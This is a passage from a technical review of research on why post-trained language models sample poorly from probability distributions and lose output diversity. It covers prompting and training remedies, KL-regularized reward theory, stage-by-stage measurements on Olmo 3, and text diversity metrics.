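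Abaskohi and colleagues also compared three small base models with their post-trained versions. They describe a slight improvement in KS@100 after post-training, but the post-trained scores they give elsewhere are lower for all three models. The score fell from 11.3% to 2.8% for Llama 3.2 1B, from 16.6% to 13.3% for Qwen3.5 2B and from 17.8% to 16.6% for Ministral 3B.

Raising the temperature improved Nemotron's score from 5% at 0.1 to 34% at 1.0 and 40% at 1.2. Reasoning before the answer raised KS@100 by at most 3.5 percentage points in the four models tested. It made no difference for one of them, Qwen3.5 35B, although the candidate numbers in that model's reasoning were much more varied than its final answers.

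Requesting ten values per call produced the largest gain, raising Nemotron from 35% to 52%. Some of that gain may come from the model avoiding repeats within each list, which the test can't detect because it ignores order.

### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

Models could fail these tests because they don't understand the distributions. To check this, Jang and colleagues used simple distributions with at most five possible answers and stated the probabilities in the prompt. They called GPT-4o 200 times for each distribution.

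| Requested probabilities | What GPT-4o produced |
|---|---|
| 70% A, 30% B | A every time |
| 50%, 30%, 20% | the first option 98% of the time |
| 50% for 1, 50% for 5, nothing between | 1 every time |
| 40%, 30%, 15%, 10%, 5% | the first option every time |

GPT-4o's answers clearly depended on the instructions. When Jang and colleagues swapped the probabilities of A and B, it switched from always answering A to always answering B. In the third case, it followed the ban on 2, 3 and 4 but not the even split between 1 and 5.

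Jang and colleagues then tried ten prompts on five such tasks. In eight, they asked for one sample per call, with additions such as examples, a warning about the model's bias or an instruction to reason step by step. The average total variation distance from the target stayed between 0.43 and 0.52. In the other two, they asked the model to describe the distribution in a single call, either by listing examples in the right proportions or by writing out the probabilities. Both prompts reduced the distance to 0.03.

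The two jobs make different demands on a model. To describe a 70/30 split, it can write "0.7" with near certainty. To sample from the split, it has to give one answer a probability of 0.7 and the other 0.3, and GPT-4o's probabilities were nowhere near that. On some targets the raw scores of its two likeliest answers differed by more than 14 nats, which makes the favourite over a million times as likely as its rival. The temperature needed to turn a gap of 14 into a 70/30 split is:

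T = 14 / ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 16.5

OpenAI's maximum is 2, at which the favourite would still be about 1,100 times as likely.

A model can describe a distribution stated in the prompt by copying the numbers, so a better test uses a distribution that the model has to supply itself. Jang and colleagues took 100 questions from American opinion surveys and asked GPT-4o to answer each one as 100 different people, each with a demographic profile. The pooled answers were at a distance of 0.46 from the real survey results. When they instead asked GPT-4o once to describe the population's answers, the distance was 0.22. Describing was also more accurate on the 25 questions that GPT-4o described worst (0.34 against 0.49), so sampling is not a safer choice where the model's knowledge is poor.

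The gap seems to widen with post-training. On a similar set of five stated distributions, the average distance rose from 0.19 in the base model to 0.34 in the post-trained model for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral 7B, and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5 7B. The base models weren't reliable either, since all three failed on both targets with five unequal options. But post-training reduced Llama's distance on a 70/30 choice from 0.15 to 0.02.

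### What predictability costs in a game

A skewed coin flip is harmless by itself, but a predictable player loses to any opponent who notices the pattern. West and Potts measured this loss in rock-paper-scissors and in hide-and-seek, where the same kind of all-seeing opponent searched the most likely hiding place. The prompts explained the game and asked for the next move, but did not tell the models to be unpredictable.

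The table shows the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. Scores are the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

| Player | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | +71.4 |
| Base | −15.0 | +51.0 |
| Tulu, supervised fine-tuning only | −21.3 | +6.2 |
| Tulu, with DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu, full recipe | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Meta's post-trained version | −50.1 | −38.0 |

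The best possible score of 71.4 in hide-and-seek implies seven hiding places, since a random hider would then escape six times out of seven. The program always searches the place the model is most likely to choose, so the share of rounds the model loses is roughly the average probability of that place. This share was 24.5% for the base model and 69.0% for Meta's post-trained version, compared with 14.3% for a random hider.

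These scores show the worst case, because few real opponents can see a model's probabilities, and one who had to learn the model's habits by playing would win less often. The scores still suggest that post-training affects more than the response to the word "random", because the game prompts didn't depend on that word.

### Random numbers from outside the model

To draw from a stated distribution, a model has to work out the probabilities, obtain something random and convert it into an answer. Gu and colleagues tested only the last step by putting a random number between 0 and 1 in the prompt. In one example, the number was 0.639 and Qwen3 32B had to choose from seven colours. Multiplying 0.639 by seven gives 4.47, which falls in the fifth of seven equal intervals, and the model correctly chose the fifth colour, purple.

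When given a number to convert, Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters chose evenly among ten digits, while the two smaller models failed. The models that passed all had the same p-value, 0.23, probably because they converted the same numbers without a mistake. Converting to a bell curve required at least 8 billion parameters. The larger models can therefore do the arithmetic, so their failures in ordinary calls must come mainly from the random step.

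Models can also imitate a random number generator, a program that calculates its output from a starting number called a seed and always gives the same output for the same seed. Gu and colleagues gave models the program's code and a seed, and had them work through the calculation in their reasoning. Qwen3 8B produced the correct digit 97.5% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 94.3%, but Qwen3 1.7B did so only 21.3% of the time. When the models chose the seed themselves, they favoured certain seeds, so the bias returned. Jang and colleagues found the same weakness when they told GPT-4o to follow a sampling procedure step by step. The random number it made up for the procedure was skewed, so its distance from the target was still 0.48, compared with 0.52 for a plain request.

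Sampling can also fail when the model runs real code. Gemini models called Python's random number function correctly but usually set no seed. The system that ran the code seems to have started each run from one of the same few seeds, so separate calls often repeated values. Sampling became reliable only when the prompt told the model to set the seed from something that changes, such as the current time. Gemini 3 Pro did this consistently, but Gemini 2.5 sometimes omitted the seed. Gu and colleagues suggest giving models a generator that keeps its state between calls.

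### Randomness from the model's own text

A model's replies already contain some randomness, because the software draws every token by chance. *String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) tries to use this randomness with a prompt that tells the model to write a random string first and then calculate its choice from the string. Models often add up the characters' numerical codes, divide the sum by the number of options and use the remainder to pick one.

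This works even if each character is far from random. Suppose a model chooses between two options, and each character has an odd code 70% of the time. If the characters are independent, the probability that the sum is odd differs from one half by:

½ × (2 × 0.2)ⁿ for a string of n characters

Each character is 0.2 away from an even chance, so using one character leaves an error of 0.2, while using five leaves only 0.005. Misaki and Akiba prove a general version of this result and another for characters that partly depend on each other.

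The scores here are Jensen–Shannon divergences, which are zero for identical distributions. On an uneven choice between two options, GPT-4o scored 0.010 with the string and 0.117 with an ordinary prompt, the same score a model would get by always choosing the likelier side of a 70/30 pair. On an uneven choice among nine options, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 improved from 0.138 to 0.018. The method helped in 24 of 25 combinations of model and task. The exception was QwQ-32B flipping a fair coin, which it already did well.

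A post-trained model can use very little of its available randomness when it answers directly. A test based on single answers measures how the model spreads probability over those answers, not how much randomness could enter a longer reply.

However, the strings themselves have patterns. In *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models*, Guo, Lv and colleagues (2026) asked six models for 1,000 random strings each. Kimi K2.5 used only 29 of the 95 permitted characters. In another test, Qwen3.5 27B repeatedly began its strings with "K7mP9xQ2". If a model repeats whole strings, adding up their characters can't make its answers independent.

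Guo and colleagues therefore have the model write two strings of 16 characters, shuffle each one and compare them position by position. The model writes 1 where the first string's character has the higher code and 0 otherwise. It reads the 16 digits as a binary number and divides by 2¹⁶, which gives a value between 0 and 1 to convert into the requested distribution. A preference for certain characters affects both strings equally, so neither is likelier to have the higher character:

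P(1) = ½ × [1 − P(tie)]

If a model used 29 characters equally often, ties would occur 3.4% of the time and the probability of a 1 would be 0.483. This calculation assumes that the two strings are independent, which they may not be when a model writes both in one reply.

The method had the smallest Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap in 24 of 25 combinations of model and distribution. For a uniform number between 0 and 1, Claude Opus 4.6 had a gap of 0.72 when asked directly, 0.24 with one string and 0.14 with two. A perfect sampler would stay below about 0.10 in 95% of such tests, so Claude improved greatly but was still not accurate. Using strings generated by a program instead of the model reduced the error further. The method also makes each answer longer and more expensive, and Guo and colleagues warn against using it for security.

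### Listing answers with probabilities

Verbalized Sampling avoids the random step by having the model describe several options at once. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking for five jokes about coffee with a probability for each. Software can then draw one joke using those probabilities. Jang and colleagues used the same structure when they asked for a description of survey answers, and they found no significant difference in accuracy between the two.

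The method depends on how well the model can estimate the probabilities. In Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), *Sample What You Say*, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters could usually name a distribution and its parameters. But when it listed answers with their probabilities, the typical list was 0.71 away from the target, about as far as its samples were. The gap between describing and sampling therefore looks different in a small model, which can repeat a distribution's definition but can't work out the probabilities that follow from it.

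For variety, the stated probabilities may not matter much. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares Verbalized Sampling with a plain request for all possible answers in one list. On simple questions, with up to 100 answers allowed, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possible answers with the plain request and 77.6% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. For Llama 8B, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%. Most of the benefit seems to come from letting the model see what it has already written, as in the sequence tasks.

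### Training a model to sample what it states

Arabi and colleagues tried to correct the model's probabilities directly with reinforcement learning. The usual method scores each answer separately, but a single coin flip is neither right nor wrong. Giving every answer in a group the same score doesn't work either, because the training method, GRPO, subtracts the group's average from each score, leaving every answer with zero.

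Their solution draws 64 answers to the same prompt and scores each one by how rare it is among the others:

score = 2 × (target probability of this answer − its share among the other 63)

Suppose a model simulating a fair coin produces 48 heads and 16 tails. Each head scores 2 × (0.5 − 47/63) = −0.49, and each tail scores 2 × (0.5 − 15/63) = +0.52. Training then makes tails more likely and heads less likely until the shares match the target.

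They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on five families of distributions, such as biased coins and binomial counts. They measured excess distance, which is the total variation distance minus the amount a perfect sampler would show by chance with the same number of draws. The median excess distance fell from 0.477 to 0.101 on the training targets, excluding one family with many rare outcomes, and from 0.589 to 0.376 on five kinds of distribution not used in training.

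| Method, on the unpractised distributions | Excess distance | General knowledge (MMLU) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.589 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Verbalized Sampling | 0.518 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Best temperature for each target | 0.478 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Supervised training on the probabilities | 0.406 | 48.2% | 28.1% |
| Scoring by rarity | 0.376 | 58.3% | 52.8% |

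Supervised training fitted the distributions used in training even better but seriously damaged the model's other abilities. Scoring by rarity avoided this damage, which suggests that a model can stay useful while sampling more faithfully. On unfamiliar distributions, however, more than 60% of the error remained, so the model had not learned a fully general method of sampling. One coin in the study should have landed heads 0.5% of the time. The model gave heads a probability of 68% before training and 4.1% afterwards, which is still about eight times too high.

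### Does the text become more varied too?

Misaki and Akiba provide the most direct evidence that random characters can influence the content of a model's text, and not only its choice among listed options. They adapted their string prompt to NoveltyBench, which measures how many different answers a model gives to open-ended requests. The string made answers more varied than raising the temperature or rewording the prompt did, without lowering their quality.

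Varying the wording of the question can also supply random input. Jang and colleagues gave four open models five open-ended survey tasks and rephrased the question from call to call. This raised the entropy of the answers by 0.98 nats on average, which multiplies the effective number of answers by about 2.7. Changing only spaces, punctuation and similar details raised entropy by 0.01 nats.

Using a random number to control one named feature may not make the rest of the output more varied. With their two-string method, Guo and colleagues got Qwen3.5 9B to place between 24% and 26% of correct quiz answers at each letter, whereas a plain request had put 64% at C. They didn't report whether the questions became more varied. In the coat task, the model drew separate seeds for gender, ethnicity, height and colour. The results moved closer to the targets, but only 5.4% of coats were brown, compared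 with a target of 14.3%.

There is less evidence on this point for training. *PRISM* (2026) describes a method that teaches a model to vary its answers on demand, and reports that the method preserved diversity during reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. Arabi and colleagues worked only with answers from a fixed set and left free text to future work. Scores on the benchmark of Abaskohi and colleagues rise with measures of useful creative output but not with the number of distinct answers, so they don't settle the question either. A direct test would be to train a model on coins and dice alone, then compare the variety of its stories before and after.

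## Why training narrows the distribution, and at which stage

Post-training can be expected to narrow a model's output distribution somewhat, but the size of the narrowing is harder to explain. Theorists have proposed several mechanisms, and measurements of diversity after each stage of training provide some evidence about which ones matter.

### The distribution that reward training aims for

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers want high scores from the reward model, but they also want the model to stay close to its starting point so that it keeps writing coherent text. They usually measure how far it has moved with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

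KL(π, π₀) = Σ π(y) ln [π(y) / π₀(y)]

Here π(y) is the trained model's probability of giving answer y, and π₀(y) is the starting model's. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Training tries to maximise the average reward minus a penalty:

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − (1/β) KL(π, π₀)

A large β means a weak penalty. (Some papers use β for the weight of the penalty itself, which is the inverse.) Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the distribution that solves this problem:

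π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(β r(y)) / Z

Z is the sum of the numerators over all answers, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting π* into the objective gives J(π) = (1/β) [ln Z − KL(π, π*)]. Since Z doesn't depend on π, the objective is highest when KL(π, π*) is zero, which happens only when π equals π*. DPO is designed to reach the same solution.

The formula multiplies each answer's starting probability by the exponential of its reward, so small differences in reward can have large effects. Suppose a model is initially equally likely to choose any of ten numbers, and the number 7 earns 0.1 more reward than the others.

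| β | Probability of 7 | Probability of each other number | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 10% | 10% | 10.0 |
| 20 | 45% | 6.1% | 6.7 |
| 50 | 94% | 0.6% | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | about 10⁻⁴⁴ | 1.0 |

Always answering 7 would raise the average reward by 0.09, but it would also give the model a divergence of ln 10, or 2.30, from its starting point. At β = 20 the penalty for this divergence is 0.115, which is more than the gain, so the best distribution stays quite varied. At β = 50 the penalty is only 0.046, which is less than the gain.

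The gap of 0.1 could arise even if nobody wanted more sevens, because a reward model is a neural network and will rarely give exactly the same score to "7" and "4" as replies to the same request. Such arbitrary errors could help explain why the number that Ansari's models produced most often frequently changed during post-training.

A small majority among raters can have the same effect. In the Bradley–Terry model, the standard model of preference data, 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B when A's reward is higher by ln 1.5, or about 0.41. If the two answers start out equally likely, a model trained with β = 1 gives A 60% of the time, matching the raters. With β = 10, it gives A 98% of the time.

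### When the formula predicts collapse

Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes Z:

π*(a) / π*(b) = [π₀(a) / π₀(b)] × exp(β [r(a) − r(b)])

If two answers earn the same reward, the exponential is 1, and the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the starting model for any β. Training could still remove replies that contain no number, but it would not change the distribution among the valid numbers. For a fairly even base model, the formula therefore predicts a collapse among the numbers only if their rewards differ and the penalty is weak enough for the difference to matter.

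In the extreme case, there is no KL penalty and training maximises reward alone. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) observe in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that this unavoidably leads to collapse. With the penalty, the starting model acts like a prior belief and the reward like evidence that updates it.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to argue that a KL penalty prevents collapse, because every answer the starting model could give keeps some probability. That probability can be too small to matter in practice. In the table's last row, every number is still possible, but users would only ever see 7.

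GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They describe a penalty weight of 0.001, or β = 1,000, as common. They argue that with a penalty this weak, solving the training problem perfectly will often produce a model with a single dominant answer. Collapse would then be the correct solution to the problem the developer set, so better optimisation or more computing power wouldn't prevent it.

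Their argument also covers equal rewards, but whether that case counts as collapse depends on the definition. They call a distribution diverse only if all high-reward answers have high probability. If the base model gives one right answer 15 times as often as another, the formula keeps that ratio, so the result isn't diverse by their standard. But training hasn't made the balance between those two answers any more uneven than it was in the base model. Equal rewards can explain why training fails to add variety, but not why a fairly even base model becomes uneven.

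When two answers have different rewards, β determines which becomes more likely. In one of their examples, two good answers earn rewards of 0.75 and 1.0, and the starting model gives the lower-reward answer about 6.7 times as often. That answer remains more likely until β reaches about 7.6. Near that value, the model gives both answers about equally often, but a developer would have to choose β specifically for that pair.

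GX-Chen and colleagues also asked Qwen2.5 3B for a random integer, either 1 or 2, and gave a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Across several penalty weights and repeated runs, all but one of the ordinary runs collapsed to a single answer, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured. The formula can't explain this collapse, because under it two answers with the same reward should keep their starting ratio.

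Their remedy raises the reward of rarer good answers by just enough to cancel their disadvantage:

bonus = (1/β) ln [π₀(common answer) / π₀(rare answer)]

If the starting model gave 1 in 80% of cases and 2 in 20%, and β were 100, the bonus for 2 would be only 0.014. With the bonus, the model learned in many runs to give 1 and 2 almost equally often. In a test of Qwen3 1.7B on open-ended questions, the average number of distinct answers among ten was 4.0 before training, 3.9 to 4.0 after ordinary reinforcement learning, and 4.1 to 4.6 with the bonus. The ordinary methods caused little measurable loss in that test, so reward training doesn't always narrow a model's answers much.

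### How training can go further than the formula

The formula describes where training should end, but real training takes small steps based on samples and may end elsewhere. *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* (TurnTrout and MichaelEinhorn, 2023) suggested that the steps themselves might contribute to the narrowing.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, make this argument mathematically. They consider a model that raises its average reward by following the slope of the objective, with no sampling noise. The ratio between two answers then changes at this rate:

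d/dt ln [p(i) / p(j)] = p(i) a(i) − p(j) a(j)

Here a(i), the advantage of answer i, is its reward minus the model's current average reward. Each answer's advantage is multiplied by its probability, so a common correct answer gains more than a rare correct one. The common answer then becomes more common, which makes its next gain larger.

Sinha and colleagues say that this makes collapse inevitable even when rewards are equal, but their equation doesn't support a claim that broad. If every possible answer earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and nothing changes, so the feedback requires some answers that earn a lower reward than others.

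Suppose a model answers "1" half the time, "2" 30% of the time and something invalid 20% of the time, and only valid answers earn a reward. Under the equation, the ratio of "1" to "2" rises from 1.7 to about 3.7 by the time invalid answers have fallen to 1%. The answers become less balanced but are far from collapsing to a single choice, and the drift slows as invalid answers disappear. A KL penalty, which the equation leaves out, would pull the ratio back towards its starting value.

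To fix this, they divide each reward by how often the answer appears in the current group of samples, much as Arabi and colleagues scored coins and dice by rarity. On a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, ordinary training settled mostly on one region, while the modified version found all four. The improvement was much smaller on a four-dimensional grid.

Sampling noise may also narrow the distribution, even when every answer earns the same reward. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model that repeatedly samples its own answers and trains on all of them equally. On average, a step leaves each answer's probability almost unchanged, but any single step moves it up or down by chance. Suppose a model gives two answers equally often, and a step is equally likely to shift the split to 60/40 or 40/60. The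 average is still 50/50, but the entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.673 nats either way, and such losses add up over many steps.

They prove this under a condition on the shape of the entropy function, and then test a prediction that entropy should fall on average even if every sample earns a reward of −1. This is surprising because such training pushes hardest against the most common answers, which might be expected to make the distribution more even. They argue that the fall would come from rare but large drops in entropy, and their experiments showed such drops.

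Most of the collapsed runs in the experiment with 1 and 2 ended at 1, which implies that some ended at 2. Noise would also explain the runs that ended at 2, because chance drift can turn the less likely of two equally rewarded answers into the more likely one, while a formula that preserves ratios can't. Huang and colleagues also found that common techniques for reducing noise, such as subtracting the average reward, slowed the loss of entropy.

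### Raters who prefer familiar text

The mechanisms so far would work with any reward. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, look instead at the people who supply the preferences. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process, so raters may favour typical text even when it is no better. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias and add it to the reward:

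r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln π₀(y)

The base model's probability π₀ stands in for how typical an answer is, and α is the strength of the bias. Substituting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives:

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + αβ) × exp(β r_true(y))

Among equally good answers, training then raises the base probabilities to a power greater than 1, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature. The base version of Olmo 3 gives its most likely digit about 14% of the time. If the other nine were equally likely, α were 0.57 and β were 10, the power would be 6.7 and that digit's probability would rise to about 59%, even if raters had no opinion about digits.

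*Verbalized Sampling* estimates α from HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Among 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness, raters found the more typical answer more helpful. The estimate was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the measure of typicality and 0.65 with GLM 4.5. These values come from average probabilities per token on one rating scale, so they can't be applied directly to other training runs, and the calculation for digits is only an illustration. Typical answers might also be clearer or better organised, in which case part of α would reflect real quality.

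The number experiments separately test whether typicality bias is the main cause. If it were, post-training would strengthen the base model's favourite number and leave the ranking of the numbers unchanged. The results for 1 to 10 fit this prediction, since most base models already favoured 7. The results for 1 to 30 fit it poorly, since only three of Ansari's 15 models kept the same favourite after post-training, although he gave base and post-trained models different prompts.

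Many developers now use models as raters, and these models may share the bias. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that model judges give higher ratings to text they can easily predict. It also reports that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but barely changes which text it rates highly as a judge. If so, the bias should not get much worse with each generation of models trained using post-trained judges.

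Each of these accounts describes conditions that would be enough to cause narrowing. To learn which of them applied to a particular commercial model, researchers would need its reward scores, penalty weight and training checkpoints, which developers rarely publish.

### Following one model through its training

The formulas also leave out supervised fine-tuning, which has no reward. It pulls the model towards the distribution of its training examples, so narrow examples should narrow the model's answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that fine-tuned models could have too little variety or too much, depending on the model and the data, with no built-in tendency towards either.

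Karouzos and colleagues looked for the stage at which diversity disappears, using 13 versions of Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters and 15 tasks, from mathematics to stories. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt and measured how far apart the answers were in meaning. The versions belong to three lines of training that start from the same base model:

- The Think line learned from written reasoning by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, before going through DPO and reinforcement learning.
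- The Instruct line continued from the fine-tuned Think model, with examples from more sources and without written reasoning, and then went through the same later stages.
- The RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

| Line | Change at supervised fine-tuning | Change at DPO | Change at reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
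| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The changes are percentages of the base model's semantic diversity, averaged over all tasks. Nearly all of the Think line's loss occurred during supervised fine-tuning, whereas the Instruct line also lost a good deal during DPO.

The −38 for Instruct is a net result. Its fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model, which had kept only 38% of the base model's diversity, and raised that to 62%. Training on broader data therefore restored some of the diversity that narrower data had removed. Karouzos and colleagues suspect that the Think line lost so much diversity because its examples came from only two teachers and so covered a small range of possible answers.

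They explain that DPO removes the most diversity from models that have the most left. The Think line's diversity had already collapsed, so it had little more to lose. They also attribute the loss to DPO's type of KL penalty, which textbooks often describe as favouring a single peak. GX-Chen and colleagues dispute this general description, arguing that it applies to models too simple to fit the target distribution, and that a flexible model can match a target with several peaks under either type of KL penalty.

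Other studies attribute the main loss to DPO. In West and Potts's single-number test, the Tulu versions trained with DPO chose numbers less uniformly than the one with only supervised fine-tuning. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. These results can all be right if the loss depends on the examples used at each stage, so the stage responsible may differ between models.

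#### What reinforcement learning did

The 93% for RL-Zero is surprisingly high for models trained without a KL penalty, but these models had also changed much less than the others. They solved between 50% and 61% of the GSM8K mathematics problems, about as many as the base model and far fewer than Think, and judges preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. Because they had learned little, they had little opportunity to lose diversity, so the figure can't show what longer reinforcement learning would do.

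The effect also varied with the reward. Models rewarded for following format instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity on average, and those rewarded for working code kept 88%. In the Instruct line, reinforcement learning removed 37% of the base model's diversity on GSM8K but only 5% on average across all tasks. A checkable reward seems to narrow answers most on the kind of task it rewards, so an average over many tasks can hide a large loss on one.

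#### Turning off the written reasoning

The Think models normally reason in writing before they answer, which might itself make their answers more similar. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues made the models skip the reasoning by starting each reply with an empty reasoning section. Skipping the reasoning lowered accuracy by 18% on GSM8K and 32% on the programming problems in HumanEval, but left semantic diversity about the same after every training stage. The largest exceptions were small increases on story writing and on IFEval, where the increase recovered about a sixth of the lost diversity.

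The format therefore probably did not cause the collapse. But the models had never been trained to answer this way, and a model trained to give direct answers from the start might behave differently.

#### Separating data from method

Think and Instruct use the same sequence of methods with different data, which is why Karouzos and colleagues emphasise the data. They claim only that where the collapse occurs varies with data composition. The two lines also differ in their starting points and in whether their examples contain reasoning, and each was trained only once. Separating the causes would require training the same base model on every combination of data and method, ideally several times each.

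### Wrong answers removed, right answers lost

Some of the lost diversity came from models giving fewer wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from real narrowing on six tasks. For example, if the average distance between answers falls by 0.20 overall and by 0.12 among correct answers, they count 60% of the loss as real narrowing and the rest as the removal of errors.

| Task | Share of the loss that is real narrowing |
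|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | less than 10% |
| MBPP (programming) | 38% |
| Three sets of mathematics problems | 57% to 64% |
| IFEval (format instructions) | 83% |

The method can compare correct answers only when a model gives at least two to the same question. The base model will more often fail to do so on hard questions, so its correct answers come disproportionately from easy ones. The result also depends on the measure of diversity. On a measure of program structure designed for code, the Think model's correct programs were much more alike than the low figure for HumanEval suggests.

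Requests for a random number avoid most of these difficulties because every number in the range is a correct answer. The narrowing that Ansari measured among valid numbers is therefore entirely a loss of diversity among correct answers.

### Larger models

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) found in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* that larger models keep less variety after post-training, even though they have more capacity to remember what they learned before it. The researchers asked Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, for stories beginning "Once upon a time". They then had another model label eight features of each story, such as the location and the main character's name, and calculated the entropy of the labels.

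Larger models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones before post-training, but less varied ones after it. Asking post-trained models to brainstorm first or to write several stories in one reply increased variety, though not to the level of the base models. Variety still fell with model size under these prompts, except when Llama models wrote several stories in one reply, where it stayed roughly constant.

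Springer and colleagues suggest that larger models fit the fine-tuning examples more closely and therefore reproduce more of the examples' narrowness. In their training runs, models that fitted the examples better wrote less varied stories, and so did models trained on more examples. They also fine-tuned a model on about 200,000 short stories with 5, 14 or 48 equally common topics. The fewer topics the training stories had, the fewer the model used. Because the method stayed the same, this is better evidence for the effect of data than a comparison of Olmo's two lines.

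#### Keeping the choice of subject separate

Annotation-anchored training is meant to prevent this loss of diversity by separating the choice of what to write about from the skill of writing it. During pretraining, short tags before each passage describe its topic, setting, people and so on. During fine-tuning, the model sees the tags for each example but isn't trained to predict them, so it should keep its original range of subjects while it learns to write better answers. When a user asks for a story, the model first generates tags such as "LOCATION: Baghdad" and then writes a story to match.

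Springer and colleagues trained small models from scratch to test this. The table gives the entropy of the story labels.

| Model | 0.6 billion parameters | 1 billion | 2.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary base model | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
| Annotation-anchored | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |
| Annotation-anchored, but answering without tags | 6.26 | 6.48 | 7.01 |

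For the largest model, the method reduced the loss from 1.68 to 0.26, about 85%, with almost no change in average accuracy on standard tests. For the model with 1 billion parameters, it removed only 56% of the loss. The loss from ordinary fine-tuning didn't grow steadily with size in these models (1.38, 1.83 and 1.68), so the evidence for a size effect comes mainly from the released Qwen and Llama models, whose developers may have post-trained the different sizes differently.

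Developers can't simply add the method to an existing model. When Springer and colleagues used it to fine-tune an ordinary base model with 1 billion parameters, entropy reached only 7.06. They tested the method only with supervised fine-tuning, so later preference optimisation or reinforcement learning might still narrow the choice of tags.

#### Size and random numbers

West and Potts's results seem to conflict with the pattern for base models, since their larger Llama base model chose numbers less uniformly than the smaller one. Ansari's models point the other way:

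| Base model | Distance from uniform before post-training | Increase after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.498 | 0.241 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.110 | 0.674 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.445 | 0.515 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.196 | 0.750 |

In both families, the larger base model was more uniform and lost more of that uniformity in post-training. This resembles the growing gap that Springer and colleagues found with stories, but here the post-trained models all ended up far from uniform whatever their size, so the larger ones lost more mainly because they started out more uniform.

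The larger Llama model may imitate people better, which would explain its more varied stories and less uniform numbers, since people write about many different subjects but often choose 7 when picking a number. Researchers could check this by giving both tests to the same base models and comparing the models' number choices with people's as well as with a uniform distribution.

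## Randomness tests compared with text diversity metrics

Few people use a language model mainly to pick numbers. To measure how varied a model's stories, summaries or advice are, researchers sample several answers to the same prompt and calculate a diversity score from the text. The common scores can move in opposite directions on the same answers because they use different rules for when two answers count as alike.

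### Counting words

The simplest scores count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams in a set of answers, U, divided by the total number, T:

distinct-n = U / T

Longer texts score lower because common words such as "the" keep coming back. Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) tries to correct for this. It divides U by the number of different items one would expect from T random draws out of a vocabulary of V items:

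EAD = U / {V × [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^T]}

Karouzos and colleagues average this over n from 1 to 5. The correction is quite weak. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and a text of 10,000 words, the expected number of different words is about 9,500, so the correction raises the plain ratio by only 5%. Real English prose of that length has far fewer different words, so a longer set of answers still tends to score lower.

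Self-BLEU adapts BLEU, a machine translation metric that measures how many of a translation's n-grams also occur in reference translations. Self-BLEU treats each answer as the translation and the other answers as the references, then averages the scores, so a higher result means less diversity.

### Comparing meanings

Word counts can't detect that two differently worded answers mean the same thing. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine between two lists is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. SBERT diversity, named after the Sentence-BERT family of embedding models, is the average distance over all pairs of answers:

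D = 1 − average of cos(i, j)

The Vendi score uses the same cosines but expresses the result as a number of answers. The researcher arranges the cosines of K answers in a K × K table, divides every entry by K and calculates the table's eigenvalues λ, which add up to 1. Then:

Vendi = exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

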